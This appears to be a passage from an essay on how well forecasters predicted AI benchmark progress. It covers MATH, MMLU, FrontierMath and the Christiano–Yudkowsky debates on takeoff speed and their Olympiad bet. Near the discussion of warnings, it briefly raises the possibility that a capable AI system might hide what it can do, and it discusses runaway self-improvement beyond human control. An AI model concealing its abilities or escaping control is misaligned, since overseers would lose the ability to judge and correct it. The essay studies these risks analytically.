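| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, end of 2026 | 12 | About 7% | 14% | At least 33% | At least 1.1 too low |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, end of 2026 (Manifold) | 10 | 31% | About 64% | 97.6% | 3.1 too low |

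All these forecasts looked about a year ahead, yet their errors range from 0 to 3.1, so the horizon explains little of the difference between them. Prieto also found no effect when he compared questions with horizons under a year to those with horizons of about two years. A longer horizon must matter eventually, but a short one does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

The starting score explains more. Forecasters did worst on two of the tests where models began near zero, and did well on MATH once the record had reached 50%, which left less room for error. When scores are near zero, people tend to forecast by adding points when they should multiply. Todd admits that he made this mistake and had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Tier 4 does not fit the pattern, since its forecasters started from 31% and made the biggest error in the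 table.

More past scores helped forecasters less than one might expect. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had earlier results on Cybench, but some ignored the trend. On FrontierMath they had only two very different scores from a month apart, yet their median forecast was nearly exact. Todd's account of his own errors suggests why a longer history can mislead. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster pace seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one, and the new pace continued. The panel's forecast for METR's horizon seems to have been a similar compromise between the two.

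Accuracy varied somewhat by type of forecaster. Todd judges that superforecasters and the public were the most cautious, that AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks it would have been reasonable to expect whatever the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen. This is one writer's judgment, and company leaders have some control over what their companies release and when.

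In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the five benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference was well within chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Their higher forecasts helped them beat most others on Cybench but led to their worst results on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. The project lists only staff who agreed to publish their names, which may leave out some who did badly.

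The 2025 respondents did better than the 2021 contestants partly because they expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast. The same expectation made their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified too high, because scores there were already close to the limit. In 2026, Manifold traders also expected Tier 4 scores to double within the year. That would have been a bold forecast for almost any earlier benchmark, but it was still much too low.

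## Does continuous progress give grounds for prediction?

In 2026 Epoch's index of many benchmarks kept rising at its usual pace, while the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 ran far ahead of the forecasts. Anyone who hopes to read future abilities off a steady curve like the index relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The quantity that drives AI abilities has grown continuously so far.
2. It will go on growing continuously.
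3. Forecasters can extend a continuous quantity into the future.
4. Forecasters know what level of that quantity each ability needs.

If all four are true, we can say roughly when each ability will arrive. If any one of them fails, the dates are guesses.

### Past and future continuity

"Continuous" here means roughly "smooth". There is good evidence that past progress was continuous on averages such as Epoch's index, but the evidence for single tests is mixed, since the record score rose fairly evenly on MMLU but not on MATH.

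The best reason to expect progress to stay continuous comes from Paul Christiano, who gave it in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the logs (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). On 14 September 2021, the two discussed a 2018 essay in which Christiano had argued that AI will transform the economy gradually. He thinks competition makes progress gradual, because when many well-funded teams work on a problem, somebody has already made the easy gains, and the best system rarely leaps ahead of the second best. In his view, big jumps happen where few people have worked. He said AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was such a jump because a large laboratory had entered a field that individual programmers had led until then.

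This fits MATH quite well, because few people had seriously tried the test before Google did. But it is hard to apply in advance. In 2021 many people were already working on language models but few were teaching them mathematics, and Minerva belonged to both fields. A forecaster who considered language modelling as a whole would have expected small steps, while one who considered only the work on mathematics would have allowed for a leap.

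### From a quantity to an ability

Suppose an index of general ability is now at C and rises r points a year. An ability that requires level D will arrive in (D − C)/r years. If the index rises 14 points a year, an error of 14 points in D moves the date by a year. At the 6 points a year that Epoch found for ordinary models, the same error moves it by more than two years.

An error about a test's difficulty can be less serious for a forecast date than for a forecast score. A four-point error about Tier 4's difficulty could have made a forecast score wrong by 34 points, but it would have put the date for passing 50% less than four months too late. Even so, the 2021 forecasters' date for 50% on MATH was three years too late.

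D is especially hard to estimate for an ability that no system has yet shown. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10 trillion operations a second. He extended the trend in computing and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed his forecast three decades later, they agreed on the computing curve but disagreed about the forecast. Yudkowsky thought that everything Moravec had derived from the curve was wrong, because AI also needed better algorithms and Moravec had left out that second curve. Christiano answered that a forecast of human-level AI around 2030 would still make Moravec one of the most accurate people of his time. They could not agree on which of the two dates Moravec had meant, and Cotra thought he had cared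 about the $1,000 computer all along.

A gradual change in a cause can also produce a sudden change in its effect. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron yields 0.999 new ones on average, the number of neutrons falls to about 0.005% of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If each yields 1.001, the number grows nearly 22,000-fold. An engineer who raised the factor smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001 would see very little happen for most of the way.

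Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives a similar case for AI, in which a system's effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a benchmark improvement, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but nobody has the measure that would show this until later.

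### Why continuity sets no limit on error

In mathematics, a quantity is continuous if you can make its change as small as you like by taking a short enough stretch of time. That stretch can be arbitrarily short, so a continuous curve can be arbitrarily steep.

Take a score that has been 6.9% for as long as anyone has measured it. Let t be the time in years from the day of the forecast, and suppose that from then on the score follows

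score = 6.9 + 118 × e^(−1/t).

At t = 0, this curve's slope and all its higher derivatives are zero, so it joins the flat stretch before it smoothly, with no jump or corner.

| Time after the forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.9% |
| 3 months | 9.1% |
| 6 months | 22.9% |
| 12 months | 50.3% |

With 25 in place of 118, the score after a year would be 16%. Every such curve fits the past record exactly, so a forecaster who knows only that progress is continuous cannot choose between them, however long and accurate the record is.

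A limit on how fast scores can rise makes prediction easier. If a score can rise at most L points a year, and a record cannot fall, then after h years the record will be between its present value and L × h points higher. A forecast of "no change" is wrong by at most L × h points, and a forecast in the middle of that range by at most half as much. The MATH record rose 43 points in the year to June 2022. If 43 points a year is the limit, a forecaster who starts from 6.9% can predict that the record a year later will be between 6.9% and about 50%.

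| Time ahead | Highest possible score | Largest error of a forecast in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.5% | 1.8 points |
| 3 months | 17.7% | 5.4 points |
| 6 months | 28.4% | 10.8 points |
| 1 year | 49.9% | 21.5 points |
| 2 years | 92.9% | 43 points |

The limit is useful for predictions a few months ahead. A year ahead, it allows any score from 6.9% to about 50%, and after two years and two months it no longer rules anything out.

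The limit is also only a guess from experience. In September 2021 a forecaster could have based one on LAMBADA, where the best score had risen about 42 points in a year. That limit would have allowed the best MATH score to rise 31 points in the nine months to June 2022, to 38%, but Minerva scored 50.3%. A limit of 43 points a year, applied to Tier 4 in late February 2026, would have allowed a rise from 31% to about 54% by early September. The actual score was 97.6%, although Epoch's corrections to the test may account for some of the rise.

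Extending a trend line assumes a different limit, on how much the slope can change. If the slope changes by d points a year on the day of the forecast, the error after h years is d × h. Epoch's index rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it, so a forecaster who extended the old line from that date would have been about 14 points too low after two years. That error is roughly what the index now gains in a year, and the index is the smoothest measure in this field.

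Continuity does support predictions about order. A continuous quantity that starts at 7% and ends at 50% must pass 20% on the way. How long it takes to get from 20% to 50% again depends on its speed.

### Jumps, short forecasts, dates and warnings

People who describe AI progress as continuous may be making any of four claims, and the two benchmarks bear on them differently.

| Claim | MATH | MMLU |
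|---|---|---|
| Successive systems differ by small steps | False of the published records, which went from 6.9% to 50.3% | Roughly true: the largest of the four steps in log-odds was twice the smallest |
| Forecasts up to a year ahead are accurate | False for June 2022, true for June 2023 | False for June 2022; for June 2023, true of Steinhardt and Metaculus but not of Hypermind |
| Forecasters can date an ability in advance | False: 50% came three years early | False: Gopher passed the June 2022 median almost seven months early |
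| Dangerous abilities come with a warning | Not tested | Not tested |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Progress can come in small steps while forecasters still get the dates wrong, as happened with MMLU. Forecasts a year ahead can be good even after a large jump, as they were for MATH in 2023. And someone who knows only that weaker versions will appear at least two years before the dangerous one has a useful warning, even with no idea when either will appear.

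Christiano expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander explains that if Christiano is right, everyone will see that something extraordinary is under way, and there will be time to test systems slightly weaker than humans and to involve governments. If he is wrong, researchers must have their safety methods ready before they can try them on the kind of system that matters. Alexander also gives two reasons from Yudkowsky why steady technical progress might not be visible in time. Regulators may keep useful products off the market until long after they work, and a capable AI system might hide what it can do.

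MATH and MMLU measure exam performance, not danger, so neither can show whether warnings will come before a danger does. MATH does show that a published record can rise without notice. Someone who had asked in 2021 to be told when AI systems passed 20% would have been told on the day they passed 50%. MMLU would have given more notice, because its record rose in four steps between December 2021 and March 2023.

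### What each man expected of trend lines

The second chat took place on 20 and 21 September 2021, while Hypermind's forecasters were still entering their predictions for MATH. Christiano said that trend extrapolation works far better than other kinds of forecasting. To judge a prediction quickly, he would ask whether it extends a trend and how far ahead it goes. He offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, model size, computing costs and revenue from AI products.

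Yudkowsky agreed that some trends hold, and he had seen people use them well to make predictions about solar power and computer chips. But he thought this worked only for quantities whose history already showed a smooth curve, and that the important events would come from somewhere else. He also saw that a bet would be hard to arrange, because both men would forecast the next few years as a superforecaster would, by extending any straight trend lines. If a test already had two years of results, he would not necessarily predict a break in the trend.

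Christiano guessed that the value of OpenAI's Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky, by contrast, said he would not be justified in being very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. His forecast was so broad that hardly any result could count against it, and Christiano complained that someone making such forecasts should not claim that events had proved other people wrong. Cotra added that Yudkowsky was less uncertain than he claimed, since he was more confident than Christiano that very powerful AI would come soon.

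Cotra proposed MATH as a test and was surprised that Yudkowsky would not bet on scores rising faster than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky replied that he would first want to know that Christiano was not simply using the same default as he was. Christiano said he would look at how scores improved with model size and how much models would grow. He would also allow for hard problems on which scores stay flat for a while and then climb. The two made no bet.

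Later in the chat Cotra suggested that upward breaks in benchmark trends should count in Yudkowsky's favour, especially breaks in the trend of scores against model size. Christiano agreed that any big break of that kind would be significant evidence. Such a break came nine months later, when Google published Minerva, which scored about five times what the trend line in the original MATH paper implied for a model of its size.

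By the standard they had agreed on, this break slightly favours Yudkowsky. The trend line came from models that could solve almost none of the problems, and Christiano had warned that scores stay flat at that level. He had also said that the number of such breaks mattered more than whether one happened, and he cared most about economically valuable tasks, which don't include competition mathematics. Yudkowsky had declined to predict the break, so he cannot claim to have foreseen it.

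Christiano and Yudkowsky cared most about how an AI system might improve itself until it was far beyond human control, which they call "foom". Here they agreed about continuity but disagreed about speed. Christiano found it obvious that a system able to do this in two years would exist before one able to do it in two hours, and Yudkowsky agreed. They differed over how much earlier it would exist. Christiano thought the time needed might halve every year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings, so at that pace there would be about 13 years of warning. If each halving took half as long as the one before, because AI systems were doing more and more of the research, all 13 would fit into two years. Yudkowsky expected a threshold beyond which everything happens quickly, and was sure only of a couple of hours' warning.

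### Curves that people draw afterwards

Yudkowsky's main objection to trend lines was that people can always find one afterward. "Trend lines permit anything," he said. Even if the world ended in three minutes, one could fit a curve to the last few years that matched this outcome.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this question using Go as an example. Christiano pointed out that Go programs had improved by about one stone, a standard unit of handicap, per year from 1980 to 2015. By his figures, the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, so it was about on trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the unit in hindsight because it made the result look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

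That reply answers the charge of hindsight, but the same graph is also evidence against the trend, because the next versions of AlphaGo improved much faster. Using the Elo scale from chess, Christiano put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five. After subtracting a few years for better hardware and flaws in the measurement, he settled on an estimate that AlphaZero was roughly ten years ahead of schedule, up from five or six earlier in the same conversation.

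MATH is similar. Its record from 2022 onwards is fairly straight in log-odds, but nobody in the 2021 contest had said that log-odds was the scale to use, and the slope became known only with the later scores. OpenAI's Alexander Wei described another regular pattern in July 2025. His post, reproduced in the forum thread *openai claims imo gold medal*, orders four mathematics tests by the time top humans need per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, 1 for MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A forecaster who had this list in 2021 would have known the order in which AI systems would master the tests, but not the dates.

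To guard against hindsight, a forecaster can specify the measure, the scale and the slope before the results come in. Few curves have been tested this way, and the results are mixed. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, seven months, proved too long. Epoch's index has done better so far. Epoch fitted a slope of 15.5 points a year to data up to December 2025, and 14 to data up to September 2026. The two fits share most of their data, so this is a weak test.

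Without an agreed measure, each man could also interpret new results in his own way. In their third chat, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky said that this, if true, flatly falsified Christiano's view of present-day AI. Two weeks earlier, he had noted another result as slight evidence for Christiano's view.

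### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question on which their numerical forecasts differed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts of whether an AI system could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to a system solving the hardest problem of a contest, and perhaps 20% to a bronze or silver medal.

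They bet credibility rather than money. If AI won gold, that result would be twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If AI did not win gold, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and the same person should trust him about a tenth more than Yudkowsky. Christiano measured these changes in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if it did not. Christiano agreed with readers that neither man had thought about the question for long, and that people might reasonably change their minds by much less.

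In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's problems. Simon Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes Wei as saying that the model worked through two exam sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google reported a gold the same month. There was some argument about the terms of the bet, and on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that it concerned systems that existed before the contest, and that looser phrases such as "by the end of 2025" came from early in the discussion. The market resolved to yes, and a reader of the bet post reports that Christiano confirmed it. A gold medal does not settle the forecast about the hardest problem, because contestants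 can often win gold without solving it.

Yudkowsky therefore won, though his forecast still made the outcome unlikely. Under the logarithmic rule his penalty is 1.8 and Christiano's is 2.5. In the XPT, which asked a similar question later in 2022, experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Some estimates were higher. One reader of the bet post put the chance at 30% on intuition, and another said he had found Manifold's price at 58% and bet it down to 40%, which he thought "a steal".

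Christiano had written in advance that a loss would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50% and suggest that his error bars were too narrow. He did not think it would tell him much about extending trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend, or about continuity in crowded fields, because few people had worked on it. He had a good case on both points, but he also made an allowance for Go because few people had worked on it, and MATH needs the same allowance. If gradualists set aside every field that was uncrowded when its scores jumped, only a few benchmarks are left that could test their view.

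The Olympiad was also an unusually clear case of gradual progress whose timing forecasters got wrong. An AI system reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, and gold followed a year later. The silver result gave observers a year's notice, but both men had made their forecasts in early 2022, and those were far too low.

### Two readings of the 2021 miss

Gradualists can say that the 2021 forecasters were right about the kind of progress but wrong about its pace, which measurement can correct. If scores rise by no more than 43 points a year, a three-month-old score is at most 11 points out of date, and a one-month-old score at most 4. The MATH record was more than a year old when Minerva appeared, and regular tests of new general models would have raised it to davinci-002's 19.1% first. The forecasts made in July 2022 started from a recent score and were good. On this view, the remedy for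 a surprise like Minerva is to test often, publish the results and revise the forecasts.

The remedy would have only partly helped with MATH, because the remaining step to Minerva would still have been very large. It also assumes that people can act as fast as they can measure. Across two Manifold markets, the estimated chance of a Tier 4 score of 80% or more went from 16% to almost 99% in five weeks of 2026. Traders corrected the forecast quickly, but a company or government that needed a year to prepare would have learned far too late.

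Critics can answer that a smooth curve helps only forecasters who know beforehand which quantity is smooth, how fast it moves and what level matters, and that in 2021 nobody knew any of these for MATH. Forecasters learned them by being wrong once, which did no harm because MATH is an exam, and they could try again a year later. With a dangerous ability there may be no second try, so people who worry about one care most about how well forecasters do the first time they meet a new test. The first forecasts on MATH, LiveCodeBench Pro and Tier 4 were much too low, though the AI Digest respondents did well on FrontierMath at their first attempt.

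Christiano's side would reply that a dangerous ability will differ from a new exam because companies will have spent enormous sums on the systems that lead up to it, and people will have used and measured those systems for years. The dispute then depends on how often well-studied trends break upwards, and Yudkowsky, Cotra and Christiano nearly found a way to measure this. Yudkowsky wanted to bet on a portfolio of trends because he could not say which one would break. Cotra pointed out that Christiano's view implied an expected number of breaks in any such portfolio. Christiano said he would take the bet if anyone could give him a way to count the breaks. The chat ended without a list of trends or a definition of a break.
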